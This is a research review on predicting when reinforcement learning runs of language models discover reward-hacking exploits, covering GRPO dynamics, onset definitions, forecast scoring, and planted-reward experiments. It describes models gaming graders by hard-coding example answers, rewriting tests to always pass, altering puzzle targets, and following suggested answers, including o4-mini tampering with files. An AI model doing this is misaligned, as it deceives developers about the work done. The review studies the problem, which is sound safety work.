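# Predicting whether a reinforcement learning run will discover an exploit

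## What is forecast, when, and how a forecast is scored

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, and sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. An output or action that earns reward this way is an exploit, and reward hacking is using exploits to earn reward. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the problem as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward".

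Reinforcement learning agents were finding exploits before today's language models existed. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets laid out along the course. It circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

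One training run may discover an exploit early, while another with the same settings discovers it much later or never. Most attempts to predict this are from 2026. They differ in the outcome predicted, how much of the run is observed first, and how the forecast is scored, so good results from two studies may answer different questions.

### The training loop

A run begins with a starting model, usually one that can already do some of the tasks. At each step, the training program draws a batch of prompts and has the model write several answers to each. Each answer is called a rollout. A grader, which may be a test suite, a rule-based checker or a second language model, gives each rollout a reward. An update then changes the model's parameters to make well-rewarded rollouts more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, train a small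 model on mathematics problems with 32 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt. That makes 256 rollouts a step, or 76,800 over a run of 300 steps.

"Well rewarded" needs a standard of comparison. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method behind most of the experiments on this subject, the standard is the other rollouts for the same prompt. *DAPO* (2025) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that sets how strongly an update reinforces a rollout:

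advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one rollout in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the lone success gets an advantage of about 2.6. If six of the eight had succeeded, each success would get only about 0.6. These advantages are the same whether the successes were honest or exploits. If all eight succeed, or none do, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. An optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model still applies.

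The company Prime Intellect, in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), argues that exploits arise because a reward has to be measurable and is therefore always simpler than what people intended. In *SimHack*, for example, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) took problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and included a few worked examples in each prompt. A program earned full reward if it passed either the complete test suite or just the examples in the prompt. The model could therefore write a real algorithm or a few lines that recognize the example inputs and return their answers.

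Tests not shown in the prompt can tell these apart. Deng and colleagues count a program as an exploit only if it passes every printed example and none of the other tests. They put a half-right algorithm that happens to fit the examples in a separate class. Most of this research relies on a true score of this kind, a measure of the intended task that is hidden from the model and not used as reward. Without one, a rise in reward from better work looks the same as a rise from hacking.

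### Whether, which and when

A forecast can predict whether any exploit will take over, which exploit it will be, or at what step it will happen. The first helps someone decide whether to launch a run, the second helps someone with a week to repair the grader choose which flaw to fix, and the third helps someone choose how long to train.

Lyu and colleagues watch for 14 kinds of empty answer that a judging model might wrongly accept. They call the first kind to pass their threshold the winner, and treat separately whether a run has a winner and when. A forecast of which exploit will emerge also needs care, because the first to appear is not always the most common in the final outputs. Deng and colleagues ask mainly when an exploit will appear. The research group EleutherAI asks, for each type of coding exploit, whether the model will ever use it often.

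Any forecast of whether a run will discover an exploit has a deadline, even if it is unstated. Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "Tuesday" in stories about an ancient forest, where the starting model almost never wrote it. When the run stopped at step 100, the word was in 47.7% of the stories and still becoming more common. If the threshold for an exploit taking over is half of all stories, this exploit did not take over, but it very likely would have in a slightly longer run.

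### Before the first update, or in the early steps

When a forecast is made before the first update, researchers can still change the recipe, meaning the full specification of a run: the starting model, the prompts and their order, the number of rollouts per prompt, and the learning rate. Deng and colleagues let the forecaster sample the starting model and study finished runs of other recipes in the same environment, but not see any update, intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) or log from the run being forecast. Lyu and colleagues work under a similar restriction, sampling the starting model and testing the grader before training starts.

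A forecaster has more evidence in the early steps of a run than before it starts. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, ask successive checkpoints whether a given program is correct, whether the grader would pass it, and why. The forecaster also knows what the run has sampled so far, which nobody could know beforehand. But some compute has already been spent, and the warning has to arrive while there is still time to act on it.

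Two related kinds of work are easy to confuse with early forecasting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that reads the logs of a finished run and identifies when the hacking began, which is useful for diagnosis but not prediction. EleutherAI does predict from the first two or three checkpoints, but its models learned exploits by imitating worked examples, without any reward. Random sampling, which makes real reinforcement learning runs hard to forecast, has little effect in that setting.

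### Onset has no common definition

Onset is the step at which exploiting passes some stated threshold. The studies disagree about the threshold, and about what they are counting.

| Study | What it counts | Onset, or the event to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Training rollouts labelled as hacks | First step with at least 50% |
| Prime Intellect | Responses containing a secretly rewarded word | 50% of responses |
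| Beigi and colleagues | Programs that pass at least 80% of a weak test suite and under 10% of the full one | At least 25% at two successive evaluations |
| EleutherAI | Successful exploits of one type | Over 10% of outputs at any time before training ends |
| Lyu and colleagues | Wrong answers of one kind that the judge accepts | A rise of 5 points over step 0 at two successive evaluations |
| Wang and colleagues | Reward gained from a planted bias, and how common the matching shortcut is among top-scoring outputs | First step at which both pass their thresholds |

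Elsewhere the threshold is as low as 2% of episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at a task. Lyu and colleagues measure the rise from step 0 so that mistakes the judge was already making do not count as hacking. They evaluate 200 outputs every ten steps, so a five-point rise is ten outputs, and their onset steps are multiples of ten. A threshold of half the rollouts is hard to cross by accident, but by the time a run reaches it, the exploit dominates the run.

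The choice of thresholds matters more when the exploit spreads gradually. Wang and colleagues dated the exploit in each of six runs using twelve pairs of thresholds, combining three for the reward gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the shortcut's share (15, 20, 25 and 30%). In one run, all twelve dates fell between steps 91 and 95. In another, where the model had to learn a rigid three-part layout, they ranged from step 301 to step 443. They report the most frequent date as the reference, which is step 301 for the slow run, and score a forecast against both this date and the whole interval. A forecast of step 383 is therefore 82 steps off the reference date but has no error when scored against the interval.

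The number of onsets to predict also depends on the threshold. Lyu and colleagues count nine onsets in 24 of their runs. They would count twelve if a rise of 2.5 points at a single evaluation were enough.

Lead time, the number of steps between a warning and onset, also depends on how onset is defined. An alarm at step 280 in the slow run just described would come 21 steps before onset by the loosest pair of thresholds and 163 steps before it by the strictest. Lead time depends on the alarm's threshold as well. In the training that Beigi and colleagues followed, onset came near step 164. Their combined warning score passed 0.35 near step 124, a lead of about 40 steps, while one of its three components had passed its own threshold of 0.25 by step 27, a lead of 137. Readers can therefore tell almost nothing about how early a warning was from a lead time reported without the thresholds for both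 onset and the alarm.

### Why two runs of one recipe differ

Runs begin to differ because of chance in sampling. An exploit that the starting model rarely produces has to appear in a rollout before the grader can reward it. If it appears on average once in 10,000 rollouts and each step has 256 rollouts, the average wait is 39 steps, but about one run in thirteen will go 100 steps without seeing it. Rewarding the exploit makes it more likely, so the model samples it more often and collects more reward for it. This widens the gap between a run that sampled the exploit early and one that did not.

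*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) isolates this effect in a simulation of GRPO where only the random draws vary. About half of the 1,000 simulated runs that started from an exact tie ended up with the behaviour that earns only a side reward. All 300 runs that started away from the tie ended up with it, but at very different times, with a median of 2,433 iterations and the middle half between 1,669 and 3,570. In the second case, a forecaster could be certain of the outcome and still be far off on when it would happen.

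Luck matters less when the exploit is common from the start. In one experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), before reinforcement learning began, wrong answers made up 56.2% of the answers the grader accepted. That share rose with all five seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), to an average of 97.8%. Even a fixed seed does not guarantee an identical run, because common training software leaves some randomness, according to *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026).

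When an exploit starts out rare, a recipe has no single correct onset step. A forecaster can instead predict that a fifth of the runs will reach onset by step 80 and half by step 120, and someone can check that by training enough seeds. Deng and colleagues pose the problem this way and train ten seeds for each of the eight recipes in their main test. If a run never crosses their threshold, they record its last step as its onset. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but it treats a run that would have crossed one step later the same as a run that would never have crossed.

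### Scoring a forecast

For "whether" and "which", the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the share of all possible pairs, each made of one case that turned to hacking and one that did not, in which the forecast gave the hacking case the higher score, with ties counting half. If two exploits took over, with scores of 5 and 2, and three did not, with scores of 3, 1 and 0, the forecast has five of the six pairs in the right order, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1. EleutherAI had 6 positive and 10 negative cases, which make 60 pairs, so each misordered pair would lower its AUROC by less than 0.02.

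AUROC can make a forecast look better than it is when positives are rare. Lyu and colleagues have 336 cases, 14 patterns in each of 24 runs, and only nine were exploited. A threshold low enough to catch all nine might also flag 5% of the other 327. That would produce about 16 false alarms and 9 correct ones, yet the AUROC could still be well above 0.9. For forecasts of which pattern will be exploited, a simpler measure is how often the top-ranked pattern was the one exploited. A random pick among the 14 would be right one time in 14.

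Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. In one set of 21 runs by Lyu and colleagues, 13 had a score, computed before training, that reached a chosen threshold. Of those 13, 12 had an onset, a precision of 92%. Precision means little without the base rate. Here 12 of the 21 runs had an onset, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 57%. The threshold was the lowest score at which an exploit had taken over in these same runs, so it could not have missed any of the 12. Testing such a threshold on new runs would be fairer.

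Two measures score forecasts of when onset occurs. The relative error of the median onset is the gap between the forecast median and the real one, divided by the real one. If five seeds reach onset at steps 80, 95, 100, 140 and 300, the median is 100, and a forecast of 111 has an error of 11%. The slow seed at 300 does not distort the median as it would the mean, which is a reason to prefer the median. Spearman's rank correlation measures only how well the forecast orders the recipes, from 1 for perfect agreement to −1 for a complete reversal. If four recipes have real median onsets of 50, 90, 120 and 200 and forecasts of 60, 130, 110 and 400, the forecast swaps the middle two and the correlation is 0.8. The forecast of 400 is twice the real onset but doesn't lower the correlation, because that recipe is still ranked last. Rank correlation is therefore useful for choosing among recipes but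 not for deciding when to stop a run.

A developer who plans to stop a run before onset cares more about the runs that reach onset early than about the typical run. Deng and colleagues therefore also score forecasts of the 20th percentile, the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. They use the pinball loss, which here penalizes a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early. If the true value is step 100, a forecast of step 120 receives a penalty of 0.16 and a forecast of step 80 receives 0.04.

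There is a tradeoff between lead time and precision, because an alarm that responds to weaker signs goes off sooner and more often. For example, if four of ten runs will reach onset, a sensitive alarm might flag eight runs, including all four, 60 steps before onset. A stricter alarm might flag four runs, three of them correctly, 20 steps before onset. The stricter alarm raises precision from 50% to 75%, but it misses one run and gives less warning. Which alarm is better depends on how much is lost by stopping a healthy run.

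## Theory: how often an exploit is sampled, rewarded and reinforced

An exploit can take over a run only if the model produces it, the grader accepts it and the updates then make it more common. A forecaster can estimate the first two before training by sampling the starting model and testing the grader on wrong answers. It is harder to predict how fast the exploit will then spread, and two simple assumptions about its growth can give onset times that differ by a factor of 50.

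### The chance of a first reward

Let p be the starting rate, the probability that the starting model produces a given exploit in one rollout. Let f be the grader's false-positive rate for that exploit, the share of such wrong answers that it accepts as correct. One rollout then yields a rewarded exploit with probability pf. If p stays fixed, the chance that M rollouts yield none is (1 − pf)^M, which is very close to exp(−Mpf) when pf is small. Therefore:

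chance of at least one rewarded exploit ≈ 1 − exp(−Mpf)

Mpf is the expected number of rewarded exploits in the whole run. Exposure is the same product for a single step, or the starting rate times the false-positive rate times the number of rollouts per step.

Take the 76,800 rollouts in one of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, and suppose the grader accepts the exploit 60% of the time.

| Starting rate | Expected rewarded exploits | Chance of at least one |
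|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.046 | about 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.46 | about 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6 | about 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 46 | nearly 100% |

Seeds of the same recipe are most likely to differ in whether they find the exploit when the starting rate is in the middle of this range. If a lab trained ten seeds at a starting rate of 1 in 100,000, about four would sample a rewarded exploit at some point and about six never would. A run's chance of sampling one is between 10% and 90% for starting rates from about 1 in 440,000 to 1 in 20,000. Almost every run misses the exploit at lower rates and finds it at higher rates, where seeds differ mainly in when they find it.

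The band depends on the length of the run. With ten times as many rollouts, the same chances apply to exploits ten times rarer. Exploits in the band are also far too rare for a few thousand samples of the starting model to reveal.

### How many successes a run needs

The formula gives the chance that reinforcement of an exploit can begin. The exploit may still not become common, because a single reward rarely changes a model much. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many successes a run needs for a rare behavior to become common in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which, for example, a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. They made the switch to the hammer rare in the training games, then ran GRPO with a reward for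 getting out of the room. Switching to the hammer is a correct solution rather than an exploit, but GRPO reinforces both in the same way.

Before each run, the starting model was used to compute the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 such groups expected, 50% with about 35, and 90% with about 80.

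That spread is wider than sampling luck alone would produce. If every run needed exactly 35 successful groups and the success rate never changed, a run expected to get 28 would have about a 10% chance of reaching 35, and a run expected to get 43 would have about a 90% chance. The extra spread probably comes from early successes making later ones more likely, and from differences between the starting models. Most outcomes were also at one extreme or the other. In a set of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of nine test rules, 53 for all nine, and only 19 for some of them.

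The number of successful groups predicted these outcomes better than the number of successful attempts, because a second successful attempt in the same group adds little. Runs with groups of 4 and runs with groups of 256 each made 102,400 attempts and found the hammer about equally often, but 9 of 10 runs with the small groups learned the switch, compared with 1 of 10 with the large ones. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed the model the same 400 problems eight times each instead of once, all 10 runs learned the switch, up from 1 of 10, because each repeat made a new group.

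The expected number of rewarded exploits can therefore overstate the danger from an exploit that works on only a few prompts. If each rollout on a prompt has a 1% chance of a rewarded exploit, a group of 8 rollouts has a 7.7% chance of containing at least one, close to the expected number of 0.08. A group of 256 would contain 2.6 on average, but it has a 92% chance of containing at least one and counts as only one successful group however many it contains.

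The threshold of 35 does not carry over to every run, so a forecaster has to calibrate it for each recipe. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied the learning rate, the optimizer, the version of GRPO and the size of the model, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. These changes moved the threshold, but the expected number of successful groups still predicted which runs would learn. The size of the run also matters. At one level of rarity, no run learned the switch on the normal budget, but 15 of 20 runs did with four to eight times the budget, close to the 15.1 predicted from the expected number of successful groups.

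### How strongly one success counts

Suppose the grader gives a reward of 1 to a share q of a group and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so the formula for the advantage gives two possible values:

rewarded rollout: (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

unrewarded rollout: −q / √(q(1 − q)) = −√(q/(1 − q))

The first value is large when q is small, so a lone exploit is strongly reinforced on a hard prompt, where honest attempts mostly fail. Lyu and colleagues use √(7(1 − q)/(8q)) for groups of eight, where the factor of 7/8 comes from estimating the standard deviation with a divisor of 7 instead of 8. Early in their runs, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23% of answers on hard prompts and 61 to 67% on easy ones. A rewarded answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

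This still leaves out the exploits that the grader rejects, which training pushes down. Averaging over both outcomes gives the expected advantage of an exploit:

f × √((1 − q)/q) − (1 − f) × √(q/(1 − q)) = (f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Here q is the rate at which the grader accepts the model's answers in general, which a rare exploit hardly affects. On average, the exploit is reinforced only if the grader accepts it more often than that. If the grader accepts the exploit 60% of the time (f = 0.6), its expected advantage is 1.0 on hard prompts where q is 0.2, so it would spread there. On easier prompts where q is 0.65, its expected advantage is about −0.1, so it would fade.

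Honest learning also weakens the reinforcement an exploit receives. As the model gets better at the task, q rises. For the exploit in this example, the expected advantage falls from 1.0 to 0.2 when the grader accepts half of all answers, and to zero when it accepts 60%. An exploit that first appears late in a run may therefore have no expected advantage.

Some versions of GRPO, including the one in the key-and-hammer experiments, do not divide by the standard deviation. The expected advantage is then f − q. The condition for growth is the same, but a rare success gets a smaller bonus.

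### Two predictions for onset

Take onset as the step at which half of all rollouts contain the exploit. One way to predict it is to assume that every step adds the same amount, s, to the exploit's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The share of rollouts with the exploit then follows an S-shaped logistic curve, like a gene with a constant reproductive advantage. Log-odds are zero at one half, so:

onset = ln((1 − p)/p) / s, or roughly ln(1/p) / s

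Making the exploit ten times rarer adds a fixed number of steps, about 2.3/s. The grader's error rate affects s, which increases with the exploit's expected advantage.

The alternative is to assume that an exploit takes over after earning a fixed number of rewards, K. With R rollouts per step it earns about Rpf rewards per step, which is its exposure, so:

onset = K / (Rpf)

Under this assumption, making the exploit ten times rarer makes the wait ten times longer.

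Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.046, K is 154, each step has 256 rollouts and the grader accepts the exploit 60% of the time. With these values, the two predictions agree at a starting rate of 1 in 100.

| Starting rate | Onset with constant growth in log-odds | Onset after a fixed number of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | step 100 | step 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | step 150 | step 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | step 200 | step 10,000 |

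A lab that had seen onset at step 100 for the most common exploit could not tell from that run which column was correct. In a 300-step run, all three exploits would take over according to the left column, but only the most common one would according to the right column.

The arithmetic of GRPO favours the right column while an exploit is rare. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the log-weight a behaviour gains from a batch equals a learning constant times the share of rollouts that show the behaviour times their mean advantage. A rare behaviour gains slowly because few rollouts push for it. If x is its share of rollouts and c combines the learning constant with the advantage, then while x is small:

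growth in x per step = c × x²

x after t steps = p / (1 − cpt)

This curve stays almost flat for a long time and then rises sharply near step 1/(cp), so onset is again proportional to one over the starting rate. The number of rewards needed rises only with the logarithm of 1/p. The curve is an extreme case of the rich-get-richer dynamics that *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, is meant to illustrate. Constant growth in log-odds would require an update that compensates for rarity, as natural gradient does, or a steady push from related behaviour.

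The onsets that Lyu and colleagues measured fall roughly in inverse proportion to exposure. But in their main runs, every exploit that took over began with an exposure of nearly two or more, so applying the rule to much rarer exploits is an extrapolation.

The Beam report tested its approach on alignment-related behaviours, not exploits. It compared predicted and realised gains in reward across 318 post-training runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and its advantage under the reward together predicted its change better than frequency alone. This supports using both quantities, but the gains do not show at which step a behaviour takes over.

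Both predictions also describe an average run, so they leave out how much the wait for a first reward varies between seeds. Neither accounts for the chance that the policy learns to solve the task honestly before it learns the exploit, or for competition between several exploits for the same reward.

### Traits that spread by association

Training can also spread behaviour that earns no reward of its own. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to track how natural selection changes gene frequencies. Give each output a score s for some trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not. Let w be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. Probabilities still add up to 1 after the update, so w averages 1 over the old model's outputs. The new average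 of the trait is the old model's average of w × s. Therefore:

change in the trait = average(w × s) − average(w) × average(s) = covariance of w and s

If 10% of outputs have a trait and the update multiplies their probability by 1.09 on average, the share rises to 10.9%. GRPO mostly raises the probability of outputs that score well, so the change in a trait roughly follows its covariance with reward, whether or not the trait caused the reward. Soubki and colleagues call the spread or decline of an untargeted trait "trait hitchhiking". The full equation has a second term for traits whose score can change while the output stays the same, such as a pattern in the model's internal activations. For a trait visible in the text, that term is zero.

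The first test of the equation was a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Reward depended only on a hidden quality of the action. A trait that correlated positively with this quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively became rarer, although neither trait was used to calculate the reward.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options per question. The prompts included a suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time in training, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time (25% is what guessing would achieve), the suggestions had almost no effect on it in the test.

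Soubki and colleagues distinguish hitchhiking from reward hacking, but this case is borderline. A model that copies a suggestion that is right half the time earns reward half the time without doing any arithmetic, so the habit was directly rewarded.

In this experiment, the equation's estimate of the total change came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means that the suggestion always decides the answer. This comparison mainly tests whether the samples were large enough, because the equation is true by algebra and w can be computed only once the updated model exists. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as an accounting tool. Forecasting with it would require a rule for how the covariance changes from step to step.

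Another of their experiments comes closer to a forecast, because it measured each feature's correlation with reward only at the start of training. They followed 15 features of a model's internal activations through 20 steps of training on school mathematics problems. Features that began with a positive correlation generally rose, those with a negative one generally fell, and those with almost none stayed near their starting level. The initial correlation did not predict the size of these changes, which levelled off after three to five steps while the model's accuracy kept improving.

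Hitchhiking could make a model more likely to sample an exploit. For example, if good programs often begin by restating the worked examples from the prompt, training would reinforce that habit along with the programs. A model that has just written out the examples may then be more likely to write a program that only returns their answers.

In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and reports that it held up in tests across several training pipelines and models. Its stated purpose is to find the pressures behind misaligned traits so that developers can act on them. This differs from predicting the step at which a trait takes over.

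### When the starting rate moves

The discovery formula assumes that p stays fixed until the first reward, but training on other rollouts can raise or lower it. In the key-and-hammer experiments, when the switch was too rare for any run to learn it, training reduced its already small probability by a quarter to a half. The key usually worked, so training kept reinforcing it. An exploit can become less likely in the same way while the model learns to do the task honestly.

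The starting rate can also drift upward through related behaviour. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a formula for this spillover. For each rollout, take the gradient of its log-probability, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. An update on rollout j changes the log-probability of rollout i by approximately:

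learning rate × advantage of j × (gradient of i · gradient of j)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, rewarding one rollout makes the other more likely, even if the model has never sampled it. Huang and colleagues found that pairs of correct solutions to mathematics problems were much more strongly linked when they used the same method than when they used different ones. They were studying why models lose variety in their reasoning methods rather than how models find exploits, but the formula applies to any two rollouts.

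Spillover can be large. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the model never tried the hammer on one of the nine rules during training, but its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure.

A modest drift in an exploit's rate would overturn a forecast. The exploit with a starting rate of 1 in 1,000,000 had about a 5% chance of earning a reward in 300 steps. If related behaviour raised its rate by 5% per step for the first 100 steps and the rate then stayed level, the exploit would become about 130 times as common, and its chance of earning at least one reward during the run would be about 99%.

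A strategy that works on many kinds of task can earn reward on all of them, and its starting rate on a single task does not reflect this. *Physics of RL* explores the effect with a toy model of reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward instead of simply doing what earns it. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. The boundary at which it comes to dominate is roughly a straight line when starting probability and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires diversity to rise by a roughly constant factor.

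## Experiments that plant a reward and vary how often the starting model earns it

The formulas for discovery and growth need a starting rate, which nobody can measure for an exploit that nobody has thought of. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the exploit themselves. They secretly reward something arbitrary, such as a word, and count how often the model produces it before training.

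### Six words in a story about a forest

Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The reward combined two scores:

reward = (1 − h) × visible score + h × hidden score

The visible score measures the task in the prompt. The hidden score is 1 if the response contains a chosen word and 0 otherwise, and h sets how much the word counts. The prompt never mentions the word or the bonus. For the experiment on starting rates, Prime Intellect rewarded "Tuesday" and five other words, one at a time, in the stories about an ancient forest. It picked the six words by trial and error so that they ranged from ones that suit such a story to ones that do not.

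The table gives the step at which half of the stories contained each word. The last two columns are predictions from the two growth assumptions in the previous section, both fitted to the result for "midnight".

| Word | Starting rate | Measured onset | Constant growth in log-odds | Fixed number of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 4 |
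| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 23 | 60 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 25 | 90 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | after 100 | 28 | 180 |

Prime Intellect reports that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of that rate brings onset 3 to 5 steps earlier, as expected if log-odds grow at a constant rate. "Forgotten" started out five times as common as "midnight", or 2.3 doublings, and its onset came 7 steps earlier, which is 3 steps per doubling. But only these two words support the rule, because "whisper" was in more than half of the stories before training, so its onset would be at step zero whatever the growth rate.

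Below 1%, each halving of the starting rate cost much more. It cost about 12 steps on average between "midnight" and "copper", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening at low rates, but only "ocean" and "copper", one step apart, fit that description. The three rare words all took longer than constant growth predicts, though less time than they would have needed if onset were inversely proportional to the starting rate. ("Tuesday" had almost reached half by step 100.)

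Rarity may not be the only reason that "Tuesday" was slow. The word "copper" fits easily into a forest story, for example as a copper key, and rewarding it hardly changed the other words in the stories. When "Tuesday" was rewarded, the model wrote a different kind of story to fit the word in, and nine other words that Prime Intellect was tracking shifted by more than 5 percentage points each, including a 20-point rise for "iron".

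The starting rates of the rare words are also very uncertain. Prime Intellect does not give a sample size, but I infer that it was 640 stories because all six percentages match whole counts out of 640: 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535. If that is right, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.004% to 0.87% for one story in 640, and 0.10% to 1.4% for three. If two equally common words had four appearances between them, one word would have at least three of the four five times in eight. These counts are therefore too small to tell which of the three words was the rarest.

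### Whether any rarity is safe

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to find: "Rare hacks aren't impossible, just slow." Its experiment tests this only for exploits that a run is almost certain to sample. If the batch size of 128 means 128 rollouts per step, a run has 12,800 rollouts. A word with a starting rate of 1 in 640 would appear about once every five steps even if training never made it more common, and the chance that a run never samples it would be about 1 in 500 million. A harder test would use a word with a starting rate near 1 in 12,800, which about 37% of runs would never sample.

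The key-and-hammer experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues went further into this range, with many more runs. When the pretraining games showed the switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 relevant decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. At the rarest level where any run succeeded, 10 of 30 did. At 1 in 232 and rarer, none of 90 runs learned it on the normal budget. A rate of 1 in 232 is higher than the rate for "Tuesday", but the hammer earned a reward only when the lock had changed, which happened in about 5% of games, while the planted word earned its bonus on every prompt. With a larger budget, runs learned some of these rarer switches. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues estimate that a run would need about 40 times the normal budget to have an even chance of learning a switch at 1 in 2,320.

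So the claim holds only if the run can be long enough. In a run of fixed length, some exploits are rare enough that most seeds will never learn them. The length of each run also matters even when the total number of rollouts is fixed. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split one budget into 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts, the number of seeds in which at least one start learned the switch fell from 9 of 10 to 7, 5 and 3, respectively, because each restart discarded progress that was too small to show up as success.

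Prime Intellect reports a single onset for each word and no repeat runs, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between step 18 and step 44 came from luck. It puts the cost of a run below one dollar, so ten seeds for each of the six words would cost less than $60. Even with precise rates, the ranking would apply only within one recipe, because Deng and colleagues found that a higher starting rate does not always bring an earlier onset when recipes differ.

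### Changing the difficulty of the visible task

In another set of five runs, Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the hidden word "silver" the same and changed how it scored the visible task. The prompts asked for short texts that met a list of formal requirements. One asked for five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lower case, without commas, and with the word "energy" at least twice.

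| Visible score | What happened to it | Step at which half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only if every check passes | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Easiest check only | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| 1 if any check passes | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model adopted the hidden word soonest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect attributes this to competing gradients. Each update carries limited information about which rollouts were better, and much of it concerns the task unless every rollout gets the same visible score. In that case, only the hidden word distinguishes them.

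GRPO's arithmetic supports this explanation in versions that divide by the standard deviation. Suppose that one rollout in a group of eight contains the word and that h is 0.2. If all eight have the same visible score, the rollout with the word gets an advantage of about 2.6, which would be the same if h were 0.01. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to the word, its average advantage falls to about 1.7. In versions that skip the division, variation in the visible scores doesn't change the average push towards the word and mainly adds noise.

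The last two rows fit the explanation less well. The visible score improved by 0.28 with all the checks and by only 0.18 with seven, so the run with all the checks had more to learn from the task, yet it adopted the word 19 steps earlier. That difference is almost as large as the 20-step gap between the impossible task and the average of all checks. With all the checks, the score may have mattered less once it neared its maximum, or the 19-step difference may be chance, since Prime Intellect again gives one result per setting.

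Two attempts to discourage the word "silver" had the opposite effect. In one, Prime Intellect banned the letter "v" from the text, which directly penalizes "silver". The model adopted the word more readily because the ban made the visible task so hard that its score stopped improving. In the other, an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colours brought takeoff forward from step 64 to step 41, and from step 66 to step 53 with a 3-billion-parameter model. Prime Intellect suggests that naming the topic made related words more likely, which would mean that the instruction raised the starting rate. Counting how often "silver" appears with and without the instruction, before training, would test this.

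### Cheating examples in fine-tuning data

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed the starting model by fine-tuning it on data with a few examples of cheating. The task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and returns edited versions of both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, by changing the target to a number it can reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A hidden check against the original puzzle provides the true score.

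The cheating examples got into the data by accident. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%) passed only because o4-mini had tampered with the files, usually after failing to solve the problem. Anyone who filters training data by test results could make the same mistake.

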